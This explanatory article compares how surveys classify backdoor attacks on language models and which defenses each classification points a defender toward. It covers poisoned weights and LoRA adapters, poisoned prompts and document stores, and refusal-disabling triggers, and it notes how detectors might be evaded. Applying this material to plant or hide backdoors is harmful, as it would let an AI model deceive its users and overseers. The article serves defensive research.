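# How surveys classify backdoor attacks on large language models, and what each classification tells a defender

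## What is a backdoor in a language model, and what should a classification of backdoors do?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden link between a feature of the input, called the trigger, and a behavior an attacker has chosen, called the target behavior. The model works normally when the trigger is absent, so ordinary use and testing don't reveal the backdoor. The link may be in the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or in the surrounding system, such as the model's standing instructions or a document store it draws on.

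NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces backdoor attacks to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image recognition. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels so that the trained classifier would put any image with the patch into the class they wanted. Other researchers soon applied the method to text. Language models are an attractive target because their users rarely train one from scratch and instead download weights, datasets and add-on modules published by strangers.

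Surveys published since 2023 sort backdoor attacks by how much of the model the attacker trains, the step at which the attacker intervenes, what the trigger consists of, or what the attacker wants. The property a survey sorts by is its axis. To decide which axis helps a defender most, we first need some definitions.

### A sentiment classifier with a backdoor

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) gives a harmless example that later authors still use. In it, a classifier labels film reviews positive or negative. The trigger is a rare string such as "cf", and the target behavior is the answer "positive". For one review, which complained of a lifeless film about a heinous man, the model's predicted probability of "positive" was 0.10%. Inserting "cf" raised that probability to 100%.

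A clean model classified 4.2% of negative reviews as positive when they contained the trigger strings. When the attacker knew the victim's training data, the backdoored models classified all of these reviews as positive. On reviews without a trigger, the backdoored models were between 91.5% and 93.1% accurate, compared with 92.9% for the clean model, so checking accuracy on these reviews alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

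Kurita and colleagues chose rare strings because a common word would set off the backdoor in unrelated text, where someone might notice, and later training would probably overwrite the link. But a trigger can also be an ordinary phrase, such as the James Bond film title used in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020). None of the attack's 50 poisoned training examples contained the title, so searching the training data for it would not have found them. The attack succeeded on 49% of test reviews and lowered accuracy on other reviews by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

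### What the attacker optimizes

Many backdoors come from ordinary training on a mixture of clean and tampered examples. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write the attacker's aim as a sum of two losses:

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta} \left[ \sum_{(x,\,y)\in D_c} L\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big) \;+ \sum_{(x^*,\,y_t)\in D_p} L\big(f(x^*;\theta),\,y_t\big) \right]$$

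Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ on the input $x$, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the output departs from the desired one. The set $D_c$ holds clean samples with their correct answers $y$. The set $D_p$ holds samples $x^*$ that contain the trigger, each with the attacker's target output $y_t$. Minimizing the first sum keeps the model accurate on clean inputs, and minimizing the second installs the backdoor. According to Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, training produces a backdoor so readily because the trigger almost never occurs in natural text, so the easiest way to reduce the second sum is to learn to give the target output whenever the trigger appears, whatever else the input contains.

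The formula assumes that no one trains the model after the attacker does. Kurita and colleagues dealt with the harder case, in which the attacker publishes pre-trained weights and the victim then trains them further. In that case, the attacker must minimize the loss that the model will have on triggered samples after the victim's training, which the attacker does not control.

The number of parameters trained can also vary. Full-parameter fine-tuning adjusts every weight of a pre-trained model, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of parameters and freezes the rest. LoRA, the best-known PEFT method, leaves a weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times k$ unchanged and learns two thin matrices, $A$ of size $d \times r$ and $B$ of size $r \times k$, so that the model computes with $W + AB$. If $d$ and $k$ are both 4,096 and $r$ is 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536 numbers,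 compared with 16.8 million in $W$. People can share and install the trained matrices as a small file called an adapter. Soft prompts, another PEFT method, are trained vectors that are placed before the input and don't correspond to readable words. The two-part loss still applies to both methods, with the small set of trained parameters in place of $\theta$.

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with suitable responses. The term describes the training data, so instruction tuning can update all the weights or only an adapter. Model editing changes a few chosen weights directly, usually to correct or add a fact, but an attacker can use it to add a backdoor.

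Two further techniques change no weights. In in-context learning, the prompt contains a few worked examples (demonstrations), and the model continues the pattern. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents relevant to the query from an outside store and adds them to the prompt. An attacker who controls the demonstrations or the store can make the model's behavior depend on a trigger without changing $\theta$. The two-part loss doesn't apply to these attacks because no parameters are trained. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives attacks without fine-tuning a separate expression, in which the parameters are fixed and the attacker changes only the input.

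Sources disagree on whether these count as backdoors because they define the term differently. NIST defines a backdoor poisoning attack as interference with training, and classifies tampering with retrieved documents as indirect prompt injection. *ConfGuard* (2025) also treats backdoors as typically training-time attacks. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), by contrast, lists in-context learning among the places where a backdoor can enter, along with pre-training, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (a later stage of training that uses people's ratings of answers). The wider definition suits a defender better, since someone responsible for a deployed system has to worry about its prompts as well as its weights. But it blurs the line between backdoors and prompt injection. The distinguishing feature of a backdoor is that the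 planted text takes effect only when a trigger appears.

### Injection and activation

Every backdoor attack has two stages. During injection, the attacker trains the model to link a trigger to a behavior, and during activation, the trigger sets off that behavior. The stages may be months apart, and they require different access. Makhlouf and colleagues assume an attacker who can tamper with the model's training during injection but needs only to send it text during activation.

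They also describe injection as producing altered parameters, which does not quite fit the prompt-based attacks in their own threat model. Defining injection as the moment the link enters the weights, the prompt or the external store covers these attacks too. With a poisoned document store, injection happens when the document is added, and activation happens when a later query retrieves it. With poisoned demonstrations, both can happen in a single call to the model.

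*ConfGuard* separates backdoors that the attacker triggers from backdoors whose trigger is a common word, which an unsuspecting user will eventually type. The second kind can activate without the attacker present, and the user who triggers it is also the victim, for example by receiving propaganda in the answer.

### Two measurements

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behavior:

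$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that produce the target behavior}}{\text{all triggered inputs}} \times 100\%$$

Clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. A successful backdoor scores high on both.

Measures of a backdoor's success differ more than their names suggest. Kurita and colleagues report a "label flip rate", which excludes reviews that were already positive. This makes sense because a positive review that stays positive is no evidence that the backdoor works. Their untampered model still had a rate of 4.2%, because ordinary errors also flip labels.

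When a model generates text, researchers have to define what counts as a successful attack. Makhlouf and colleagues test a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals, so they count an answer to a harmful request toward ASR. Their clean accuracy is the share of harmful requests without the trigger that the model still refuses. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had an ASR of 95.2% and a clean accuracy of 78.9%, while the small open model TinyLlama had 85.7% and 98.7%. Neither clean accuracy can be compared with the review classifier's 92.9%, which measures a different skill.

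### Five families of defense

*GradSentry* (2026) divides defenses into methods that work on inputs, on models and on data, while *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) divides them into data filtering, training and inference. For someone choosing a defense, it is more practical to group them by what the defender needs access to, because "inputs" can include both a user's query and a company's document store, which different people may control.

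Training-data screening looks for samples that stand out, and it requires access to the training set before or during training. One method, spectral signatures, searches the model's internal representations for unusual directions and discards the samples that lie along them (*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026). According to *GradSentry*, existing methods mostly compare samples with one another, so they need plenty of data and work poorly when the numbers of clean and poisoned samples are very unequal. This is a problem because attackers have good reason to poison only a few samples.

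For model repair and diagnosis the defender needs the model. Diagnosis asks whether a backdoor is there, while repair tries to take it out, for example by pruning the neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs and then fine-tuning what remains. Repair needs permission to change the weights. Diagnosis can make do with less:

- In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the defender is about to install a downloaded adapter. This person has the adapter's weights, the base model's weights, a description of the task and any test inputs they care to write. A trusted adapter for comparison is optional.
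- In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the defender can only send inputs and read outputs, with no training data and no idea of the trigger.

Defenders filter user queries while the system is running. They need access to each query before it reaches the model, and usually a helper model. ONION, a filter that Zhao and colleagues discuss, deletes each word in turn and uses a second language model to measure the change in perplexity, which is how improbable the sentence is. A stray trigger word such as "cf" makes a sentence much less probable, so the filter can detect it by the large drop in perplexity when it is deleted.

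Inspecting prompts and retrieved text means checking the standing instructions, demonstrations and fetched documents that reach the model but that the user didn't write. The defender needs access to this material. Zhao and colleagues found that defenses had focused on poisoned samples and weights, and they called for more scrutiny of instructions and demonstrations.

Checks on outputs require the model's answer and often a second model without the backdoor. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model, in which a small draft model proposes words and the large model accepts or rejects them. The operator logs the acceptance rate and looks for changes from its usual level. This requires a clean draft model and some harmless traffic for calibration, but no knowledge of the trigger or the training data.

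Some defenses fit more than one of these families. *Critical-CoT* (2026) fine-tunes a model to check the demonstrations in its prompt for signs of tampering. The defender has access to the weights but cannot see or alter the prompts. If defenses are classified by the access they require, this one belongs with model repair, even though it also protects against poisoned prompts.

### Three tests for a classification

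Computer security had this problem long before language models. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, list six marks of a satisfactory taxonomy. Three of them make good tests for a classification of backdoors:

1. Each attack fits one class only.
2. Every attack fits somewhere.
3. The class tells the reader something useful.

Howard and Longstaff show how easily a classification can fail the first test, that classes shouldn't overlap. Lists of attack types tend to include both "virus" and "logic bomb", yet a virus may contain a logic bomb. Backdoor classes can overlap in the same way. If a survey lists trigger types, training stages and model components together, a rare-word trigger planted in a LoRA adapter through instruction tuning could belong to three classes. Whether a classification passes the second test, that every attack should fit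 a class, depends partly on how a backdoor is defined, since a scheme that covers only training-time attacks has no place for a poisoned prompt. Howard and Longstaff also warn that any taxonomy approximates reality and will fall short somewhere, so a few cases that fit poorly are no reason to reject one.

A classification can easily pass the first two tests without being useful. Sorting attacks by whether their names begin with a letter from the first half of the alphabet gives two classes that never overlap and cover every attack, but no one would learn anything from it. The third test matters most, and applying it requires a purpose, which here is choosing a defense. Surveys can have other purposes. Zhao and colleagues sorted attacks by fine-tuning method partly because tuning every weight takes more computation as models get larger, which is a good reason if the aim is to follow the direction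 of attack research. A survey that is a poor guide to defenses may still serve its own purpose well.

### Applicable and effective defenses

A defender choosing a defense needs to know whether it is applicable and whether it is effective. A defense is applicable if the defender has the material and access it requires. It is effective if it lowers the attack success rate (ASR) without much loss of normal performance. Normal performance matters because a filter that blocked every query would bring ASR to zero but make the model useless.

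A defender may lack the access needed to run an effective defense, or may run one that fails against the attack in question. Someone who downloads a finished model usually cannot screen its training data, even if screening might have worked well for the developer. Any operator who sees the queries can run ONION, which deletes odd words from them. Zhao and colleagues report that it handles character-level triggers such as "cf" well but fails against whole-sentence triggers, since a fluent sentence contains no odd word to delete.

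A reader can fairly easily tell whether a defense applies to their situation by checking its requirements. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 defense papers, records for each defense what the defender must know, what data and models they must have, and what they must be able to change.

Even a single defense can vary in effectiveness. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) preserved 96.3% of the original clean accuracy on average, but the ASR that remained ranged from 7.8% for sentence triggers to 29.1% for syntactic ones. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that results varied substantially with the test setup. Over 73% of the defenses they reviewed had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two small image datasets, and performance there did not carry over to harder data. Their experiments all used image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about language models.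 Still, any ASR figure measures a defense only against a particular attack, on a particular model and dataset.

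## What does sorting by fine-tuning method tell a defender?

Zhao and colleagues released their survey in June 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They sort attacks into three classes by how much of the model the attacker trains: full-parameter fine-tuning, PEFT and no fine-tuning. They sort them this way because the attacker's computing costs grow with the size of the model. Defenders don't bear those costs, so the classes help them only if attacks in different classes also call for different defenses.

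### The three cases as formulas

In full-parameter fine-tuning, the attacker minimizes the two-part loss from the previous section over all the parameters $\theta$. In PEFT, the attacker freezes $\theta$ and minimizes the same loss over a small added set of parameters $\phi$:

$$\phi_p = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;\theta,\phi),\,y) + L(f(x^*;\theta,\phi),\,y_t)\big]$$

With LoRA, $\phi$ consists of $A$ and $B$, and the adapted weights are $W' = W + AB$. For attacks without fine-tuning, the survey's expression amounts to $y_t = f(x';\theta)$, where the input $x'$ contains a malicious instruction or poisoned demonstrations along with the user's query.

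The cost argument gets stronger with size because a LoRA update of fixed rank becomes smaller relative to the matrix it modifies. A square weight matrix of width $d$ has $d^2$ entries, while a LoRA update of rank $r$ has $2dr$, or $2r/d$ as many. In the earlier example, with width 4,096 and rank 8, that ratio is 1/256. Doubling the width to 8,192 quadruples the full matrix to 67.1 million entries but only doubles the LoRA update to 131,072, so the ratio falls to 1/512.

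### The survey's defenses follow a different division

Zhao and colleagues sort defenses under two new headings instead of their three classes. "Sample detection" covers methods that find and filter poisoned samples or triggers, and "model modification" covers methods that change the weights to remove the backdoor. They don't say which defenses suit a poisoned adapter and which suit a poisoned prompt. They come closest when they remark that one alignment check, which needs no fine-tuning, might stop backdoors hidden in instructions.

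A defender can't learn much about access from the two headings either. Sample detection includes defenses that work on different material: BFClass purges poisoned samples, ONION deletes suspicious words from a query, and CleanGen replaces suspicious words in the model's answer with words from a clean model. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) presents PSIM, which flags suspicious inputs, but the survey lists it under model modification.

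None of this is a serious fault in a survey mainly about attacks, but it means that the link between fine-tuning method and defense has to come from other sources and be worked out separately for each boundary between categories.

### Did the attacker change any weights?

A defender needs to know whether an attack changes the model's weights, because scanning the weights won't find a backdoor in a prompt, and pruning neurons won't remove it. Someone who runs a well-known open model can compare the file's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) with the published one. A match means nobody has altered the weights since publication, which leaves the prompts, the document store and the software around the model to check.

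Knowing an attack's class helps a defender rule out places to look more than it helps them find the attack. Most of the no-fine-tuning attacks in the survey put text in the prompt, but TA2 adds vectors to the model's internal activations while it runs, so an operator who read every prompt would still miss it.

*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) turned this part of the survey's classification into a benchmark, with more than 1,300 experiments covering 12 attacks, 18 datasets and 12 language models. Seven of the attacks use PEFT and five use no fine-tuning; there is no full-parameter class. The benchmark also leaves out attacks on pre-training, because few attackers have the access or resources to carry them out.

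Their main finding is that PEFT attacks beat attacks without fine-tuning on classification tasks. Most do, but the two classes overlap. On DBpedia, a topic classification dataset, attack success rates against Llama-2-7B ranged from 10.4% to 50.4% for the four prompt-based attacks and from 7.9% to 100% for the seven PEFT attacks. The weakest PEFT attack, a version of BadNets, did worse than all four prompt-based attacks.

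Clean accuracy separated the classes better. On DBpedia, it was about 97% to 98% for the PEFT attacks and 73% to 80% for the others. Fine-tuning also teaches the model the task, so some of that gap probably has nothing to do with backdoors.

ASR varied even more by method among attacks without fine-tuning. On question answering, PoisonedRAG, which plants text in a document store, reached an ASR of at least 90% on every model and dataset tested, including closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. ICLAttack, which poisons demonstrations, ranged from 12% to 72%. BadChain, which plants a false reasoning step in the demonstrations, reached an ASR of 79.4% on grade-school mathematics with GPT-3.5, but the model's clean accuracy fell from 57.3% to 4.6%, which a user would quickly notice.

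Liu and colleagues show that a poisoned document store can compromise the system of a customer who uses a closed model and can't inspect its weights. They tested no defenses, so their results can't show which class of attack is harder to stop.

### Can the defender separate the change from the model?

The distinction between full-parameter and parameter-efficient tuning is less useful. It helps a defender mainly because an adapter often comes as a separate file, which the defender can scan on its own before installing. If the base model is trustworthy, deleting the file removes the backdoor completely, along with any useful skill the adapter added.

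But people often merge an adapter into the base model, since the merged model runs as fast as the base model. Merging replaces $W$ and the detachable $AB$ with a single matrix $W'$. A defender who receives only the merged model has no adapter to delete or scan, and may not know there was one.

A defender who has the original base model can still recover the update by subtracting the base weights, since $W' - W = AB$ apart from rounding errors. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this kind of subtraction for monitoring. It breaks down the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights into singular vectors, the directions along which the change acts. The strongest directions correspond to newly learned behaviors, so the operator can watch for inputs that push the model's activations along them.

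*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) applies its detection method to instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen, which come as whole models rather than adapters. The paper reports that the method flags 56% to 100% of backdoor prompts with at most 1% false alarms, but it can detect only behaviors that appear in its calibration data.

Newer work tries to find the backdoor directly in the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' weights. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the defender translates the strongest directions in each layer into words from the model's vocabulary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a test that needs only some clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and no poisoned examples.

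Subtracting the base model's weights has limits. If someone has merged several adapters, the difference is their sum. If the backdoor was already in the base model, it cancels out and the difference looks clean. A defender who doesn't know which base model the supplier used can't do the subtraction.

The checks a defender can run depend on whether they have a trusted base model to compare with. They can run more checks on a fully tuned model with a known base than on a merged adapter with an unknown one, which is the opposite of what a reader would infer from the survey's classes.

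### Scanning adapters

Adapters are convenient to scan because they are small and come in standard formats. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network to tell clean adapters from poisoned ones by their weights alone, and released 13,300 adapters for training and testing such detectors. On Llama-2-7B, the detector was 98.3% to 100% accurate across the attacks and datasets tested. An older detector that examines a model's responses to a set of queries was 51% accurate on instruction-following adapters, about the same as guessing.

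Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used a much simpler detector. They suspected that a backdoor, being a simple rule, would concentrate an adapter's update in a few directions. For each of four attention matrices in one layer, they computed five statistics. One of them is the share of the largest singular value in the total:

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

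A high value means a single direction dominates the update. A logistic regression on the resulting 20 numbers classified all 100 test adapters correctly in each of three model families.

These perfect scores come from favorable conditions. The defender needs a labeled set of adapters for each model family, and Merenciano and colleagues used 400 clean and 100 poisoned ones. The poisoned adapters in the calibration and test sets had the same two kinds of trigger. The attacker also didn't know about the detector. An attacker who did could try to evade the detector by spreading the update over more directions, a problem Merenciano and colleagues leave open.

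Travis Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* gives a less encouraging result. It measures how unevenly the size of an adapter's update is spread over its modules. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this measure separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. (AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random poisoned adapter a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing.) On the 7-billion-parameter version, AUC fell to 0.65. The test on the larger model included only four clean adapters, so 0.65 is a rough figure, but the drop suggests that a threshold set on one model may not work on another.

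Differences in rank also caused errors. A threshold set for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This is easier to fix, because the adapter's configuration file lists its rank.

Lelle also tested adapters by running them on probe phrases and looking for unusual changes in the answers. This check carried over best between models. Thresholds from the small Qwen model worked on the larger one and on a Llama model without adjustment. When no probe resembled the trigger, the test still caught 83% to 87% of poisoned adapters with no false alarms. It did worse with a longer trigger made of common words, where one of its two statistics failed entirely. Since the test only requires running the model, it doesn't depend on the fine-tuning method and should work just as well after merging or on a fully tuned model.

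### Cleaning adapters

A defender who wants to keep an adapter's useful skill can try to clean the adapter. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for users who trust the base model and want to leave it frozen. It targets backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. The defender runs harmful and harmless prompts through the base model and the adapted model. For each layer of each model, the defender then subtracts the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones to get the "refusal direction". This direction had shifted much further from the base model's in poisoned adapters than in a clean one.

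While the model runs, the patch pushes the activation $h_l$ in each of the last eight layers back toward refusal:

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + 1.1\,b_l + 0.6\,\hat{o}_l$$

Here $b_l$ is the base model's refusal direction and $\hat{o}_l$ is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to $b_l$, both scaled to length 1. Preparing the patch took about 15 seconds on Llama-3-8B.

Across five attacks on that model, the patch lowered average ASR from 76.8% to 39.0% and accuracy on mathematics problems from 72.3% to 70.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left ASR at 78.4%, and pruning left it at 80.2%. The patch is better than either, but a backdoor that works on about two in five attempts is still dangerous. There's also no reason to expect a patch built on refusals to help against a backdoor that flips film reviews from negative to positive.

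For that kind of backdoor, Sun and colleagues had more success with fine-mixing, which blends the suspect weights with clean pre-trained ones and then fine-tunes the result. Against the one attack they tested, which used a fixed sentence as the trigger, it cut ASR from 100% to 7.2% and kept clean accuracy at 96.1%. Researchers originally developed fine-mixing for fully tuned models, so a defense designed for one class can work against an attack in the other.

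A backdoor can survive cleaning even when the ASR is low afterward. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) examines methods that estimate which directions in an adapter carry the backdoor and remove them from its weights. Cleaned adapters had an ASR of 0%, but retraining on five samples brought it back to 100% in a single pass. The loss in that pass was 0.399, compared with 2.270 for an adapter trained from scratch, which suggests that much of the backdoor had survived. An attacker would need to retrain the adapter to exploit this, so the risk is small for a company that keeps the cleaned file to itself and larger for a public hub that lets others build on it.

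### Backdoors that survive the user's own fine-tuning

The user's choice of fine-tuning method can matter as well as the attacker's, since further training on clean data may or may not erase a backdoor.

In 2024, Zhao, Gan and colleagues planted backdoors by full-parameter tuning and then fine-tuned the models on clean data in several ways. The survey discusses this work under PEFT, although it was the user, not the attacker, who used PEFT. The table shows ASR in percent for the original LLaMA model on film reviews, when the attacker knew the task but not the user's dataset. The last two columns show results for the LoRA-tuned model with a defense added.

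| Trigger | After full tuning | After LoRA | LoRA with ONION | LoRA with PSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 33.7 | 100 | 21.5 | 0 |
| Sentence | 14.2 | 100 | 93.8 | 0 |
| Sentence structure | 47.2 | 70.9 | 69.3 | 29.0 |

Full tuning overwrote much of the backdoor, while LoRA changed too little of the model to disturb it. Full tuning's advantage shrank when the attacker had the user's own dataset. In that case, the sentence trigger still worked 99.7% of the time after full tuning.

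PSIM, the detector in the last column, uses this persistence. The defender trains a copy of the suspect model with PEFT on clean text with random labels. The copy then has low confidence on ordinary inputs, near 50% when there are two possible answers. But the training doesn't break the link between trigger and target, so the copy's confidence on triggered inputs stays very high. The defender rejects any input on which the copy's confidence exceeds a threshold (0.7 worked best) and sends the rest to the working model.

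PSIM stopped the word and sentence triggers completely in these tests, and clean accuracy on the LoRA-tuned models fell by less than two percentage points. It was weaker against triggers made of sentence structure, where ASR was 55.3% when the attacker had the user's dataset. Zhao, Gan and colleagues tested PSIM only on classification, and it isn't obvious how to apply its random labels and confidence threshold to a model that writes free text.

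PSIM also worked on fully fine-tuned models. On BERT, an older language model, it cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger attack from 77.6% to 4.7%. A defender can therefore use PSIM with whichever fine-tuning method they choose.

The usual explanation for LoRA's failure to erase backdoors was its low rank. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that the main problem is that LoRA's updates are too weak and point in unhelpful directions. For a simplified linear classifier, they prove that an update overrides the backdoor once its scaling factor $s$ passes a threshold:

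$$s > \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}$$

The term $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ measures the strength of the backdoor, and $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ measures how much more the update supports the correct answer than it responds to the trigger. The other two terms are the largest singular values of the original weights and of the update. In the BERT and RoBERTa models examined, the update's largest singular value was far smaller than that of the original weights, so ordinary LoRA rarely reached the threshold.

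Their results also weaken the case for full tuning as a cure. On CoLA, a dataset about whether sentences are grammatical, ASR stayed between 98.3% and 100% after full tuning, across three models and two triggers. (Their film-review figures for full tuning and LoRA match the 2024 ones to the second decimal place, so they don't count as a replication.)

Luong and Chen propose RoRA, a modified LoRA that strengthens the update and steers it away from the main directions of the original weights. On film reviews with LLaMA and a rare-word trigger, the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning was 2.3% with RoRA, compared with 100% with ordinary LoRA. On CoLA with RoBERTa and a sentence trigger, the rate with RoRA was still 74.9%.

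## What does sorting by pipeline stage tell a defender?

Clean fine-tuning can only remove a backdoor that is already in the model, so a defender also needs to know when the attacker acted. Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then uses example answers to teach it to follow instructions, and alignment training uses people's preferences between answers to make it more helpful and less harmful. Researchers often group these two stages as "post-training". Customers may fine-tune the model again for their own tasks. At inference, the finished model answers queries and its weights no longer change.

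Three surveys sort attacks by stage, and each draws the stages differently.

### Three ways to divide the pipeline

Cheng and colleagues, who released their survey in 2023 and revised it in December 2024, combine the affected stage with the attacker's capabilities. They arrive at four classes:

- Attacking the pre-trained model with fine-tuning (APMF). The attacker plants a backdoor in a pre-trained model, and the victim then fine-tunes that model on clean data.
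- Attacking the pre-trained model with parameter-efficient fine-tuning (APMP). The victim uses PEFT instead, and the backdoor may be in the pre-trained model or in the PEFT component.
- Attacking the final model with training (AFMT). The attacker controls the training or the task data, and the victim uses the resulting model as it is.
- Attacking large language models (ALLM).

A defender can learn from the first and third classes whether a backdoor has to survive further training. An APMF backdoor, such as the poisoned pre-trained weights of Kurita and colleagues, has to survive training that the attacker doesn't control, whereas the victim of an AFMT attack does no further training.

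The fourth class is defined by type of model rather than pipeline stage. Its ten "attack surfaces" range from training to inference and include instruction tuning, in-context learning, model editing, retrieval and agents. It also overlaps with the other classes. Poisoning the instruction-tuning data of a large model that the victim uses unchanged is both an AFMT and an ALLM attack. Nor is the class strictly limited to large models, since one of its attacks, BadGPT, targeted GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are small by current standards.

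*Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind ELBA-Bench) uses just two classes, training time and inference time. The training-time class has subheadings for SFT and alignment but none for pre-training. The inference-time class covers attacks that need no training, namely poisoned document stores, poisoned demonstrations and model editing. But a hash check of the weights would reveal model editing, which changes them, and would miss a poisoned document store.

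Liu and colleagues also divide defenses into training time and inference time, but these categories don't correspond to the ones for attacks. One of their inference-time defenses adds clean demonstrations to the prompt to correct a model that an attacker poisoned during training. Their training-time defenses include merging suspect weights with clean ones, which may need no training.

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks into pre-training, fine-tuning and inference, but defenses only into pre-training and post-training. It puts BadEdit, a model-editing attack, in the pre-training class, although BadEdit works on a model that has already been pre-trained. Liu and colleagues place the same attack at inference time.

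| Survey | Classes of attack | Classes of defense |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | APMF, APMP, AFMT, ALLM | Sample inspection, model inspection |
| Liu and colleagues | Training time, inference time | Training time, inference time |
| Zhou and colleagues | Pre-training, fine-tuning, inference | Pre-training, post-training |

### Three meanings of "stage"

These surveys can place the same attack at different stages because "stage" can refer to any of three things:

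1. when the attacker acts
2. which artifact the attacker alters, such as a dataset, a pre-trained model or a document store
3. when the trigger fires.

The attacker's action, the altered artifact and the trigger can each belong to a different pipeline stage, as in an attack that Kandpal and colleagues published in 2023. The attacker acts during fine-tuning, by training a pre-trained model on poisoned data, but the altered artifact is still a pre-trained model. The trigger fires at inference, when the victim uses the model through in-context learning, and produces a wrong answer.

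Liu and colleagues classify this attack under inference. Zhou and colleagues do too, but they note that the attacker inserts the backdoor by fine-tuning. A defender who relied on the inference label might inspect the demonstrations in the prompt and find nothing wrong, because the backdoor is in the weights.

The first meaning tells a defender which later steps could have removed the backdoor, and the second tells them where to look for it. The third doesn't help distinguish attacks, because every trigger fires at inference. A survey would be more useful if it recorded the first two separately, because an attacker can alter the same weights at several points in a model's history.

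### Who holds the data and the weights

With the first two meanings kept apart, a stage says a good deal about access. The table assumes that the attacker has already acted.

| What the attacker altered | Who can inspect it | Who can repair the damage | Later training that might remove the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | The developer | The developer, or anyone with the weights | SFT, alignment, a customer's fine-tuning |
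| SFT or preference data | Whoever collected it | Whoever holds the trained weights | Any later alignment or fine-tuning |
| Finished weights | Anyone with the file | Anyone with the file | A customer's fine-tuning |
| Prompt or document store | Its operator | Its operator, by removing the text | None |

A customer who uses a closed model through an API has neither the training data nor the weights, so they can only check queries and answers.

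Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that companies often check alignment data by hand, but that pre-training datasets are too large for even the developer to check this way. They estimate that an attacker could control up to 0.27% of the training data of OLMo, an open model, through Wikipedia alone. Automatic filters help with some attacks. A perplexity filter might catch documents full of gibberish, and a toxicity filter might catch harmful dialogues, but poisoned documents in ordinary English would probably pass. OLMo's developers also didn't apply their toxicity filter to Wikipedia.

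Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, so screening them is more practical, but developers often get this data from outside contractors, one of whom could be an attacker. Screening one dataset at a time is also not always enough. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect alone can create a backdoor once someone adds clean, contrasting data.

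The stage also affects when a defender can test for a backdoor. Some backdoors switch off refusals, but a model that has only been pre-trained has not yet learned to refuse, so it may complete a harmful request with or without the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that nobody can measure such a backdoor until after alignment, however early the attacker planted it. A developer who tests only the pre-trained model would miss it.

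### Defenses under a misleading stage

Zhou and colleagues' defense classes are harder to use than their attack classes. They use "post-training" to mean after the model is built, whereas most researchers use it to mean SFT and alignment. Their "pre-training" defenses therefore include nearly everything that involves training or changing a model.

Two of these defenses, SANDE and BEEAR, repair models that already have a backdoor. SANDE fine-tunes the model until the trigger no longer produces the malicious response. If the defender doesn't know the trigger, SANDE first learns a stand-in prompt that imitates the trigger's effect, then trains the model to ignore that prompt. BEEAR fine-tunes the model toward safe behavior. Its test models included Llama-2-7b-Chat and Mistral-7b-Instruct, which had already gone through pre-training and instruction tuning.

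A company that had just downloaded a suspicious chat model could use either method to repair it. But the company might understandably skip both because they are listed as pre-training defenses and it can't repeat the pre-training.

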